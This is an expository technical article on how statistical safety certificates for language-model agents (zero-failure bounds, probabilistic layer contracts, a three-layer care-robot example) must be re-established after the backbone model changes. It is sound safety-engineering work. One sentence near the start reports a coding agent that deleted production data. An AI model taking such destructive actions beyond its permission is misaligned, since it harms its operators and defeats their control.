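# Re-certifying an AI agent's safety estimates after its language model is replaced

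## What a safety certificate for an agent states

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to decide what to do, and then does it. A person gives it an instruction in ordinary words. The model makes a plan, the program carries it out by calling tools (a search engine, a payment system, a command line) or by moving a machine, and the results go back to the model as text for the next step. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as the agent's "reasoning engine"; engineers often call a model in this role the backbone. Unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, which does nothing until someone acts on it, an agent's wrong plan may already have changed something by the time a person sees it. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a coding agent that deleted production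 data; the provider separated its live databases from its development databases only afterwards.

Builders therefore add safety layers around the backbone. A safety layer is a separate component that inspects a plan or an action and can pass, restrict or stop it. In the agent that Zhao and colleagues study, a second model, the monitor, scores the risk of every tool call. Depending on the score, a gate allows the call, refuses it and lets the agent try something else, or ends the run. Bensalem and colleagues propose three layers in sequence, with a care robot as their example.

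No layer catches everything. Testers can run the agent many times, count the runs in which a layer did its job, and use the count to make a claim, called a certificate, about runs that nobody has seen yet.

### One system, one population, one confidence level

A certificate is a bound on a probability, with a stated confidence, for a stated system and a stated population of inputs. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing such claims, for example "over this distribution of harmful requests, the system responds safely with probability at least 0.99". To certify the system, an evaluator draws N requests independently from the distribution, counts the k safe responses, and uses N and k to compute an interval for the true probability at, say, 95% confidence. A certificate can also show that a system is unsafe. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang,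 Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of statistics to long conversations and certified that the worst model tested had a probability of catastrophic responses of at least 70%.

The "system" in a certificate includes more than the model. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed procedure for deployment decisions that has not yet been tested empirically, counts the prompts, tools, permissions, memory, data sources and safeguards as parts of what a test result describes. The population also needs careful definition. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because the benchmark is only a sample of that population. An agent's certificate also concerns a wider population,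 the requests that the agent will receive in use.

A certificate for an agent tested with several language models may not hold as strongly for each model alone. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a loop in which language models translate plain descriptions into a formal design language and correct their output until a checker accepts it. On the first attempt, 309 of 604 cases passed. With the loop, all 604 did, which supports a success probability of at least 99.51% at 95% confidence. The paper states this bound only for the mixture of four backbone models that produced the cases. If each backbone supplied a quarter of them, a failure rate of 0.49% in the mixture is compatible with a rate of nearly 2% in one backbone and none in the other three. A user who runs only one of the four can therefore rely on a success probability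 of only about 98% at the same confidence.

If any of the three parts changes, the test runs no longer support the certificate as stated. If the operator swaps the backbone, the runs tested a different agent. If the agent moves to another hospital, the test requests no longer represent the ones it receives. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observed that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Raising the confidence level weakens the certified bound, but the new bound can be calculated without further testing. In *BEAVER* (2025), a method for verifying language models, going from 95% to 99% confidence on the same 300 prompts lowers the certified minimum risk by one or two percentage points.

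Replacing the language model removes the evidence for the old safety claim but doesn't show that the claim is false. The new agent may well be safer than its predecessor. Srivastava marks a claim "refuted" when admissible evidence shows a violation, and returns it to "unresolved" when its evidence has lapsed. Nobody may read "unresolved" as "safe".

### No failures in n runs

The simplest certificate comes from a test in which nothing went wrong. Suppose that each run fails with the same unknown probability p and that the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)^n. A large p would make a clean record a surprise, so one looks for the value of p at which the surprise reaches a chosen level, here 5%:

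(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The solution is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, because any larger p would make the clean record even less likely. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this limit for small drug trials, where a clean record can leave high rates possible. If none of seven patients loses hearing, the trial rules out only hearing-loss rates of 31% or more, at 90% confidence.

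Setting p = 0.01 and solving for n gives log(0.05)/log(0.99) = 298.07, so the test needs 299 clean runs to support "at most 1%". Srivastava gives 29 clean runs for 10% and 2,995 for 0.1%, so lowering the limit tenfold takes about ten times as many runs. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, gives the shortcut 3/n for the same limit.

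The 95% describes the method. If the true failure rate were above 1%, a tester who followed this plan would see no failures, and wrongly accept the agent, less than one time in twenty. That is different from a 95% probability that this particular agent fails in under 1% of its runs. Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which does give probabilities about the particular system but requires stating a prior belief. They find that an observer who starts from complete ignorance and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failure should give only even odds on its running another 1,000.

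Good agents can also fail the test. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the claimed maximum, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 runs.

With one failure among the n runs, the limit has to allow for two ways of doing so well, no failure or exactly one:

(1 − p)^n + n p (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05.

For n = 299 the solution is about 1.58%. The single failure has raised the upper limit by more than half, and a test that allows one failure needs 473 runs to support "at most 1%". A tester who plans for 299 runs, sees one failure and then adds 174 more has given the agent two chances to pass. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing this procedure, not the 5% stated in the certificate. The tester therefore has to fix the number of runs and the number of tolerable failures in advance, or use a confidence sequence, a series of limits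 that stays valid whenever the tester stops.

The assumption of independence is also questionable. Bensalem and colleagues note that every step in an agent's run depends on the steps before it, so a thousand steps are not a thousand independent trials. Counting each whole run as one trial avoids this problem. They also list the model's randomness as an obstacle, since the same instruction may produce different plans each time. The formula allows for randomness, as it does with coin tosses, but it does not hold if anything carries over from one run to the next, such as a shared memory or workspace, or a model that someone edits partway through the test.

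### Contracts, and three ways to count

An agent with several layers needs a clear division of labour, which engineers write down as contracts. A contract pairs an assumption about a component's inputs with a guarantee about its outputs that holds whenever the assumption does. For example, a doctor guarantees that the prescription will be legible and suit the patient, assuming the patient has named her allergies. The pharmacist guarantees that he will hand over the drug and dose written on the prescription, assuming it is legible and suits her. The doctor's guarantee is the pharmacist's assumption, so the two contracts form a chain. If the prescription is illegible, the pharmacist's guarantee no longer applies, though he may still hand over the right drug and dose.

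Safety layers that rely on a language model meet their guarantees only some of the time, so each guarantee comes with a probability, called its satisfaction rate. The table below shows invented results from 1,000 test runs of an agent with two layers, a plan check followed by an action check.

| | Action check's guarantee holds | Action check's guarantee fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan check's guarantee holds | 940 | 10 | 950 |
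| Plan check's guarantee fails | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

The marginal rates, shown in the margins, are 95% for the plan check and 96% for the action check, each calculated without regard to the other. The conditional rate of the action check covers only the 950 runs in which the plan check's guarantee held. The action check's guarantee also held in 940 of those, or 98.9%. The joint rate, the share of all runs in which both guarantees held, is 94%, which equals the plan check's marginal rate times the action check's conditional rate. The co-failure rate, the share of runs in which both failed, is 3%.

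Multiplying the two marginal rates gives 91.2%, which would be the joint rate if the layers failed independently. They do not, because the action check fails in about 1% of runs with a sound plan and 60% of runs with a bad one. Knowing this requires the inner cells of the table. Marginal failure rates of 5% and 4% are compatible with any co-failure rate from 0% to 4%, and so with any joint rate from 91% to 95%. A backbone update could therefore leave both marginal rates unchanged and still move the joint rate by several points. Srivastava advises using the whole range unless someone has demonstrated independence.

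Overlapping failures can be good or bad, depending on what the layers are for. If the layers check different things, a run is safe only when both guarantees hold, so it is better for the failures to occur in the same few runs. If the action check is a backup for the plan check, harm occurs only when both fail, so the concern is the 30 runs in the corner of the table.

### What can change

In the simplest kind of update, the operator replaces the agent's backbone model with another, perhaps its successor from the same provider or a competitor's model. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with a stricter gate that simply ends risky runs. An analyst can assess such a gate by replaying old logs up to the step where the gate would have acted, because the agent in those logs is still the agent in use. A new model changes the agent, so the old logs are a guide only up to the first step where the new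 agent would have acted differently. After that step, it may meet situations that no log contains.

A fine-tuned model has been trained further on a smaller set of examples, such as requests from one hospital. It keeps its name and most of its behaviour, but its numerical weights differ. A compressed build stores the weights with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Its makers intend no change in behaviour, but rounding the weights can change a close decision. Each of these is a new system under the definition above.

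A provider can alter a model, or the software that serves it, without changing the model's name, so the operator sometimes does not know about the change. Zhao and colleagues warn that logs from before such a change no longer represent the agent. Even the way a server groups requests can affect the output. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, report that practitioners at NIST's workshops found it hard to keep up with even the visible releases.

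Inputs can drift when the agent stays the same but its environment changes. For example, residents of a care home start to ask for different things, or someone rearranges the furniture. Bensalem and colleagues call this environmental drift. They also describe "generative drift", in which the model's randomness produces forms of plan that nobody had seen before. Generative drift is less convincing as a kind of change, because if neither the model nor the inputs have changed, the rare plan was always possible and a valid bound on the failure rate already allows for it.

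Srivastava suggests grading changes to the model by size. If evidence depends critically on the model, a major change invalidates it, a minor change calls for a retest, and after a patch a person only has to confirm that the evidence still holds. He offers these grades as illustrations, and the scheme has no rule for many small patches whose effects add up. Another limitation is that a label like "minor" describes the size of the edit, but whether a certificate still holds depends on how much the agent's behaviour changed, which is hard to know before testing.

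Bensalem and colleagues say that when an agent's backbone is replaced, the contracts carry over but the rates must come from new runs. Taken literally, this means repeating all the certification runs at every release, even for a layer that contains no language model. Which of an agent's certified numbers remain valid after a change of backbone, which need new runs, and how many runs are enough?

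## A care robot with three safety layers

Bensalem and colleagues describe a service robot in a home for elderly people in enough detail to calculate an answer to that question. The robot has a mobile base, a jointed arm, cameras and laser sensors, and it works on two floors among residents and staff. A caregiver tells it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three in the afternoon, check that each resident is well and has had enough to drink, bring water if needed, and leave residents alone during their rest periods. The language model turns these instructions into a plan, which must pass three safety layers. The layers differ mainly in when they act, and therefore in what information is available to them.

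### From the instruction to the motors

The user layer works before the robot collects any sensor data, using the caregiver's instruction, the caregiver's role and the home's policies. It rejects a plan that leaves out the water, that sends the robot into a room during rest hours without the caregiver's override, or that takes it through a bathroom with its cameras on. If the instruction is unclear, the layer sends it back for clarification. It also gives the other layers caps on quantities such as speed and force, and zones that the robot must not enter.

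Once the sensors have produced an estimate of the robot's surroundings, the operational layer compares it with the robot's operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a vehicle is designed to operate. In a care home these include the layout, lighting, time of day, and who has authority over which area. A clinical procedure is going on in Room 15, so the layer removes that visit from the plan and notifies the caregiver. The corridor to Room 12 is badly lit but still within the domain, provided the robot drives slowly. The layer can also reduce the robot's autonomy, for example by allowing it fewer tools or less time before the next checkpoint.

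The functional layer acts continuously while the robot moves. It has access to the robot's actual path and motor commands. One of its tools is a control barrier function, a mathematical rule that alters a command as little as possible while keeping the robot within a set of safe states. The layer makes the robot wait when a resident steps into the corridor, and limits the force of the arm when the robot hands over the water.

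The contracts link the layers as follows.

| Layer | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| User | An authorised person made the request | The plan goes only to permitted rooms, handles "if needed" correctly and breaks no policy or ethical rule |
| Operational | The user layer's guarantee holds | The robot stays within its domain, and the layer blocks every part of the plan that would take it outside |
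| Functional | The robot is within its domain and below the speed limit | No collision, no excessive force, and a correction or safe stop after any violation |

The operational layer always gives the same verdict on the same estimate, but its guarantee still needs a probability because some estimates will be wrong over many runs. Its stated assumption covers only the plan, not the sensors. The functional layer similarly depends on an accurate model of how the robot moves, which its assumption leaves out. Failures caused by a sensor or motion model therefore count against the layer's satisfaction rate. A rate measured in one home reflects that home's lighting and equipment as well as the software.

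The functional guarantee also has to be more precise before anyone can use it to count failures. It states that no collision occurs and that a violation leads to a safe stop, so a tester has to decide in advance how to score a run in which the robot bumps into someone and then stops correctly.

Information also travels upwards. In Room 18, someone has moved the furniture and blocked the place where the robot should deliver the water. The functional layer reports this to the operational layer with an updated map of obstacles, and the user layer requests a new plan if necessary. One instruction can therefore lead to several plans. If a tester counts whole runs, as independence requires, they should count the user layer's guarantee as broken in any run where that layer approved at least one bad plan.

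### Where contracts with probabilities come from

Contracts of this kind come from the engineering of embedded systems, the computers built into machines such as cars and aircraft. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, worked out the mathematics of contracts without probabilities for a European research project called SPEEDS. Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, added probabilities because manufacturers of cars and aircraft had begun to buy entire subsystems from suppliers, and often discovered design errors only when they put the parts together. Existing methods of reliability analysis could not be applied to one part at a time. With a probabilistic contract, a manufacturer could tell a supplier how certain inputs would be distributed and ask for a component that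 met its guarantee in 90% of runs.

With Axel Legay, they developed the idea into a conference paper, *Probabilistic Contracts* (Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay, 2010), and a longer journal article, *Probabilistic contracts* (Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay, 2011). The journal article covers availability as well as reliability and reduces checking a contract to standard verification problems. Bensalem and colleagues cite it throughout. Delahaye's *Publications* page also lists earlier papers with Bensalem, Nouri and Nickovic, three of the care-robot paper's nine authors.

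Early theory supports multiplying the rates of several layers only under two conditions. Delahaye and Caillaud proved that if one component meets its contract with probability at least β₁ and another with probability at least β₂, both meet their contracts with probability at least β₁ × β₂. The proof requires the components to have separate, independent random inputs, and neither component's output may serve as the other's random input. If one component's output does feed the other this way, the engineer has to rewrite the second contract so that it holds whatever value the first component sends. The robot's layers meet neither condition, because all three deal with the same plan and each works on what the previous one passed down.

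In the early theory, Delahaye and Caillaud also count differently, treating a contract as satisfied in every run where its assumption fails, since the component guarantees nothing in that case. In the invented table of 1,000 test runs, the two-layer agent's action check broke its guarantee after a sound plan in 10 runs. By this count it satisfies its contract in 99% of runs, while its marginal rate is 96% and its conditional rate is 98.9%. Bensalem and colleagues define a layer's probability in words as the rate at which its guarantee holds when its assumption does, but their formula gives the marginal rate.

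### Are three layers necessary?

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no agent can be safe with fewer than three layers, because the three kinds of safety depend on information that arrives at different times. The system has to establish whether a plan is authorised before the robot acts, since many physical actions are irreversible. It can judge whether the surroundings are suitable only after the robot has collected sensor data, and whether a movement is safe only once the robot moves, because the path does not exist before then. A designer who merges two of the layers must therefore judge something before the information is available, judge it too late, or run the checks one after the other inside a single component. They say the last option recreates the separate layers and only hides the boundary between them.

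Bensalem and colleagues say that results such as those from Agent-SafetyBench, a 2024 benchmark, are consistent with their argument but do not prove it. None of the sixteen agents tested reached a safety score of 60%, and the agents did much worse on behaviour (30.4%) than on content (68.4%).

The point about timing is convincing, because nobody can tell from the text of a plan that Room 15 is closed this afternoon. The claim about three layers is harder to defend. If any component that runs its checks in sequence counts as several layers, no design could be a counterexample, and the claim means only that some checks have to happen later than others.

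The argument against merging the operational and functional layers also counts against the proposed architecture. According to that argument, the verdict on the surroundings must be fixed before the robot starts to move, or the functional layer's conditional rate is undefined. But the operational layer keeps checking during execution and can halt the robot when conditions change, so the rate would be undefined for this robot too.

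The conditional probability is in fact well defined, because each event has a definite outcome in each run, and the order of the outcomes doesn't matter. After each run, a tester can check whether the robot stayed within its domain and whether it hit anything, and then count the runs in which both guarantees held. This argument shows that the robot's probabilities are well defined, but it applies equally to a two-layer design that records the same outcomes.

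The rule that the user layer must finish before the robot observes the world is also too strict. The robot may have to look to learn whether a resident is resting, and its new plan for Room 18 depends on what it found there. Requiring the user layer to finish before any action would serve the same purpose. The third layer would also need a different definition before the argument applied to an agent that only books travel, since that agent has no arm and doesn't move through corridors.

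None of this affects the probabilities. Calculating them requires a list of guarantees and a record of whether each one held in each run, however many components do the checking.

### Four expressions for one probability

Bensalem and colleagues call a run safe when all three guarantees hold. A robot that refuses every request could meet this definition perfectly, and they acknowledge that their framework does not address usefulness. They give four expressions for the probability of a safe run, labelled B1 to B4, and calculate each from illustrative satisfaction rates of 0.95 for the user layer, 0.90 for the operational layer and 0.92 for the functional layer.

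The rates are only loosely based on measurements. For the user layer, the cited evidence is that one guardrail, ShieldAgent, recalled 90.1% of the relevant rules in its tests, and another, AgentSpec, eliminated all hazardous actions in experiments with embodied agents. For the operational layer, the nearest figure is the 12.24% of out-of-domain queries that language models failed to recognise as such. Recognising those queries is a different problem from dealing with a badly lit corridor. For the functional layer, the cited experiments found that control barrier functions reduced violations, but the evidence includes no rate that would yield 0.92. Even if each figure were accurate, the three would describe different systems on different populations of inputs, so they could not support a certificate for one robot.

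They still serve to test the formulas. Let s be the sum of the three failure rates:

s = 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.23.

In 1,000 runs the layers fail 50, 100 and 80 times. If no two failures ever fall in the same run, 230 runs are unsafe. Any overlap reduces that number. This gives B1, a lower bound that needs no assumption about independence:

P(safe) ≥ 1 − s = 0.77.

The three guarantees cannot all hold more often than the least reliable one does, so at most 90% of runs are safe. The marginal rates alone therefore place the share of safe runs between 77% and 90%.

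Knowing how often failures overlap narrows the range. Let c be the sum of the co-failure rates of the three pairs of layers. Bensalem and colleagues set each pair's rate at 0.02, so c is 0.06. Let t be the rate at which all three layers fail in the same run, which they set at 0.004. The next table shows how much a single run adds to s, c and t, and to three combinations of them. A combination that counts unsafe runs correctly would have 0 in the top row and 1 in every other row.

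| Layers that fail in the run | s | c | t | s − c | s − ⅔c | s − c + t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1⅓ | 1 |
| Three | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

B2 uses s − c. A run with two failures appears twice in s and once in c, so subtracting c corrects the double counting. A run with three failures appears three times in each, and the subtraction removes it completely. The worst runs of all thus count as safe, and the formula can only overstate safety:

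P(safe) ≤ 1 − s + c = 0.83.

This is one of Bonferroni's inequalities, which alternate between upper and lower bounds as one adds terms for single events, pairs, triples and so on. Bensalem and colleagues print it the wrong way round, as a lower bound. Their own results show the mistake, because their value for B2 (0.830) is higher than their exact value from B3 (0.826), and a lower bound cannot exceed the quantity it bounds.

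The repair is simple. Subtracting only two thirds of c gives at least 1 for every unsafe run, as the table shows, so that

P(safe) ≥ 1 − s + ⅔c = 0.77 + 0.04 = 0.81.

This lower bound for three events is associated with Kwerel. Bensalem and colleagues cite Kwerel's 1975 paper on such bounds in support of B2. A tester who knows the three pair rates separately can get a slightly higher bound by adding the two largest to 1 − s, because all three layers cannot fail together more often than any two of them. Here the pair rates are equal, so the result is again 0.81.

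With these inputs the error is two percentage points, but it grows as the layers fail together more often. If each pair failed together in 5% of runs, every failure of the user layer would coincide with failures of both other layers, and the true probability of a safe run would be 0.87. B2 would give 0.92, which is more than the operational layer achieves by itself. Bensalem and colleagues describe B2 as valid for pair rates up to 7.7%, but the user layer fails in only 5% of runs, so no pair that includes it can fail together more often than that.

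B3 adds the triple failures back in and is exact:

P(safe) = 1 − s + c − t = 1 − 0.23 + 0.06 − 0.004 = 0.826.

B4 gets to the same probability by following the layers in order. It multiplies the user layer's marginal rate by the conditional rates of the other two layers, which Bensalem and colleagues put at 0.94 and 0.96:

P(safe) = 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857.

Out of 10,000 runs, 500 fail at the user layer. Of the remaining 9,500, 6% fail at the operational layer, which is 570. Of the 8,930 left, 4% fail at the functional layer, about 357. That leaves 8,573 safe runs. Each unsafe run counts only toward the first layer that failed, so the formula doesn't have to correct for overlap or assume that the layers fail independently.

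### Why the two exact results disagree

Because B3 and B4 are both exact formulas for the same robot, they should give the same number. One gives 0.826 and the other 0.857, so the inputs must be inconsistent.

The contradiction appears in the user and operational layers. If the user guarantee holds in 95% of runs and the operational guarantee holds in 94% of those, both hold in 89.3% of all runs. The operational guarantee holds in 90% of runs overall, so it holds without the user guarantee in only 0.7%. Since the user guarantee fails in 5% of runs, both fail in the remaining 4.3%. Bensalem and colleagues had set this co-failure rate at 2% for B3.

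With 2%, both guarantees hold in 87% of runs, and the operational layer's conditional rate is 0.87/0.95, or about 0.916. The functional layer's conditional rate is then 0.826/0.87, about 0.949. B4 now gives

0.95 × 0.916 × 0.949 = 0.826,

in agreement with B3.

Only measurements could show which inputs are more accurate, but the higher figure is extreme. It means that the operational layer fails in 86% of runs after a bad plan and in 6% after a good one. Given the marginal rates, the layer's success rate after a good plan could not exceed 0.90/0.95, or 0.947, and 0.94 is almost at that limit.

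The conflict seems to come from how Bensalem and colleagues justify the 0.94. They argue that the user layer removes 4 to 6% of plans that would have caused problems for the operational layer. This is a comparison between a robot with a user layer and one without. In the formulas, both the marginal and conditional rates are for a robot with a user layer, and they differ only in whether they include the runs in which that layer failed. If 0.90 is the rate of an operational checker working alone on unfiltered plans, it does not belong in B1, B2 or B3. A conditional rate of 0.94 would be compatible with a marginal rate between 0.893 and 0.943 in the assembled robot.

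This also changes the meaning of the paper's most encouraging result. Multiplying the three marginal rates gives 0.787, and Bensalem and colleagues present the seven-point gap between this and 0.857 as the possible benefit of filtering plans early. But the operational layer's conditional rate exceeds its marginal rate exactly when the two layers fail together more often than by chance, so in these formulas the benefit of filtering and the correlation of failures are the same quantity. Elsewhere they worry about such joint failures, because layers that share a language model may share its mistakes.

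They also warn that more co-failure makes B2 look better while the true risk rises. With the marginal failure rates fixed, this is wrong here, because the three layers check different things and more overlap between their failures lowers the risk. The warning would be right for backup layers, or if a poor model raised the marginal rates. In the main text of the same paper, they correctly say that ignoring a positive correlation makes the estimate too pessimistic.

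Bensalem and colleagues hope to use the functional layer to raise the floor of 0.77. That layer's control rule can come from a model of the robot's motion that shares nothing with the language model, so it should seldom fail together with the user layer. But 0.77 is already the floor when layers never fail together, so proof that they seldom do cannot raise it. If the two layers were fully independent, they would fail together in 0.05 × 0.08, or 0.4%, of runs, which would raise the floor only to 0.774.

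They also claim that no improvement in one layer can make up for a weakness in another, but that depends on how large the weakness is. In their example the operational rate drops to 0.75, and B1 falls to 0.62. Raising both other layers to 0.99 brings B1 back only to 0.73, and no improvement to them could bring it to 0.77, because B1 cannot exceed the rate of the weakest layer. If the operational rate drops only to 0.85, the same improvement gives a B1 of 0.83, which is above 0.77. An operator who replaces a model may well see one layer get worse and another get better, and the robot can still meet its target as long as the target is below the rate of its weakest layer.

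### What testers can use

Bensalem and colleagues report no experiments in their position paper. They describe the formulas as a target for certification "rather than deployable certificates", partly because nobody has yet shown how to estimate all the rates from runs whose steps depend on one another. The 0.857 is therefore no evidence that a three-layer robot is safe, or safer than one with two layers.

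The contracts remain useful because B1, B3 and B4 are correct as formulas, and B2 becomes a valid lower bound with the factor of two thirds. With the marginal and co-failure rates above as one consistent set of inputs, the contracts fit together as follows.

| What testers record | Formula | Probability of a safe run |
|---|---|---|
| How often each layer fails | 1 − s | At least 0.77 |
| Also how often each pair fails together | 1 − s + ⅔c | At least 0.81 |
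| The same | 1 − s + c | At most 0.83 |
| Also how often all three fail together | 1 − s + c − t | 0.826 |
| The first layer to fail in each run | Product of the conditional rates | 0.826 |

The last row requires the least work because testers need only one label per run. But testers who can establish whether each run met all three guarantees could also count the safe runs and divide by the total, which gives the same 0.826 without the formula. Splitting the probability into layers is useful only if some of the factors can be reused, for instance if the functional layer's rate from last year still holds after the operator installs a new language model. Bensalem and colleagues do not work out which of the three rates would change with the model, or by how much.

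## The care robot after its model is replaced

Suppose the care home installs a newer language model in the robot and changes nothing else. Under Bensalem and colleagues' rule, the contracts carry over and all the rates must come from new runs. This is roughly right, but some rates need much less than a full set of new runs, and sometimes the structure doesn't carry over either.

### Rules, proofs and averages

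The contracts still apply after the model is replaced because they are conditions on plans and runs, regardless of which model wrote the plan. Delahaye and Caillaud define a contract as a pair of sets, the runs that satisfy the assumption and the runs that satisfy the guarantee. A new model changes how often the robot produces runs of each kind, but not which sets a given run belongs to. The links between the layers also still hold, because any plan that meets the user layer's guarantee logically meets the operational layer's assumption. The chain rule behind B4 still applies too, since it holds for any three events.

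A satisfaction rate is an average over runs, and the language model helps determine which runs occur. In Delahaye and Caillaud's theory, a probabilistic contract consists of an assumption, a guarantee, and a probability distribution over some of the component's inputs. If an engineer includes the plan among these random inputs, a new model that plans differently requires a different contract, and the old rate does not apply to that contract.

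The engineer can instead assume the worst possible plan. A pattern of sensor noise then counts as a success for the component only if its guarantee holds under that noise for every plan it might receive. A 90% success rate calculated this way still holds after the model is replaced, as long as the model's plans don't affect the noise. Few components could reach such a rate, though. If some oddly worded plan can get past a checker under every pattern of noise, the checker's worst-case rate is zero.

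A proof also covers every case. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines proofs, tests and assumptions into a safety argument for a machine such as a car or a drone. When a user supplies a proof that a component meets its contract, the tool checks it and assigns the contract a probability of 1, without using the distribution of runs. When the user relies on tests, the tool draws runs from a distribution and calculates a lower limit on the probability from the number of passes. The limit is valid only for that distribution.

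According to Vin and colleagues, an advantage of contracts is that only the changed components need new tests or proofs. This is correct for proofs but wrong in general for tests, because by their own definitions the distribution of runs depends on all the components together. The error does little harm in their main example, an emergency braking system for cars. The radar's failures depend on the car ahead and the laser's on rain and snow, and a new throttle controller determines neither. The robot's language model, however, chooses the route and the order of the visits, and so determines the lighting and the number of people in the corridor.

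The following table applies these distinctions to a robot whose planning model has changed, on the assumption that no safety layer uses that model.

| Quantity | After the replacement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and the links between them | Keep, if tools and interfaces are the same | They are conditions on plans and runs |
| Formulas B1 to B4, with B2 corrected | Keep | They hold for any three events |
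| User layer's rate, p_U | Measure again or re-weight | It is an average over the plans that the model writes |
| Operational layer's rate, p_O | Measure again or re-weight | The model's routes and timing affect the surroundings that the layer has to judge |
| Functional layer's rate, p_F | Measure again or re-weight | The robot's movements follow from the plans |
| Operational layer's conditional rate | Measure again or re-weight | Different plans pass the user layer |
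| Functional layer's conditional rate | Measure again or re-weight | Different plans pass both earlier layers |
| Co-failure rates | Measure again | The overlap can change even if each layer's own rate does not |
| Alarm thresholds | Keep those based on physics, recalibrate those based on old runs | The new model's runs may produce different scores |
| Worst-case proof for a motion controller that shares nothing with the model | Keep, but measure how often its assumptions hold | It covers every command that the planner could send |

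Alarm thresholds appear in both categories because engineers choose them in different ways. A minimum distance calculated from the robot's braking distance remains correct whichever model wrote the plan. But the operational layer also computes a risk score, the estimated probability that the surroundings are outside the domain, and uses it to choose margins and thresholds. Suppose an engineer set the alarm at a score that only 2% of the old model's harmless runs exceeded. If the new model schedules more visits in the evening, when the cameras are less reliable, harmless runs will score higher and set off the alarm more often. If its dangerous runs score lower than before, the alarm will miss more of them.

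A proof for the motion controller still holds after the language model is replaced, provided its assumptions do. Given a model of how the robot moves, the limits of its motors and a safe starting position, it shows that the robot remains in the safe set whatever command arrives. Bensalem and colleagues note that such guarantees weaken when assumptions about the environment fail during a run. A new planner can make these failures more frequent. For example, the proof may assume a load of at most two kilograms, and the new language model may tend to have the robot carry water for three residents at once.

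A simulator built on physics may come with explicit conditions under which it is valid, while a learned one depends on its data, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned models that predict the consequences of actions. If the robot's motion model is learned, a new planner may send the robot through manoeuvres that the model's data did not include.

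Vin and colleagues give a rule for combining a proof that covers some runs with tests on the others. If the proof's assumptions hold in a share q of runs, and the controller succeeds in a share r of the remaining runs, its satisfaction rate is at least

q + (1 − q) × r.

If the load limit is met in 95% of runs and the success rate r in the other runs is 40%, this gives 0.97. If the new model meets the limit in only 90% of runs and r stays the same, it gives 0.94. The proof is still valid, but the functional layer now fails twice as often.

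This also reduces the work of testing. When a run's starting conditions show that the proof applies, ScenicProver counts the run as a pass without simulating it. A tester could similarly have the new model write a sample of plans, count those within the load limit as passes, and run the robot only on the rest.

### Easy plans and hard plans

How much can an unchanged layer's failure rate move? Suppose the operational layer contains no language model, and nobody has altered its software. It fails on 1% of easy plans, such as a single visit along a well-lit corridor, and on 20% of hard plans, which cover several rooms on both floors. The old model wrote 10% hard plans, and the new one writes 30%:

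old model: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

new model: 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%.

The layer performs as well as before on each type of plan, yet its failure rate has more than doubled. This can happen when the new model is better at its job, since a model that fits more visits into one tour may please the caregivers but also produce harder plans. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against releasing an update merely because its average benchmark performance has improved, and a model like this could improve that average while raising the layer's failure rate.

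The size of the effect depends on the gap between the two types. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the accuracy of language models under different mixtures of two reading tests, BoolQ and the harder RACE-H. GPT-4o answered about 91% of BoolQ questions and 55% of RACE-H questions correctly, so its overall accuracy falls from about 87% to 59% when the share of RACE-H questions rises from 10% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 84% on RACE-H, and its overall accuracy changed only modestly.

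The operator can use the same arithmetic to find the largest acceptable share of hard plans. If the layer may fail in at most 5% of runs, that share is (5 − 1)/(20 − 1), or 21%. Before the robot moves, the operator can give the new model a few hundred recorded instructions, sort its plans into types, and check whether the share of hard plans is within this limit. No mix of these two types can produce a failure rate above 20%, so an operator who could accept 20% would not need to know the mix.

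### When re-weighting can replace re-testing

Software engineers faced this problem with ready-made components long before language models. In *Theory of System Reliability Based on Components*, Hamlet, Mason and Woit describe how the developer of a component measures its quality, and the designer of a system uses the measurements to calculate the system's reliability without building it. But developers cannot know how buyers will use a component, and buying one would be much less attractive if every buyer had to certify it again. Hamlet and colleagues therefore want developers to publish measurements that do not depend on usage, so that each buyer can add their own usage profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs. For the robot, the measurements would be failure rates for each type of plan, and each new model would have its own usage profile.

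The method depends on a good choice of types. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which applies it to workflows with several language-model agents, requires the inputs within each type to be exchangeable in difficulty. Once the tester knows a plan's type, knowing which model wrote it must not help predict whether the layer will fail. The paper suggests defining types by features that predict difficulty, such as the kind of task and the evidence available.

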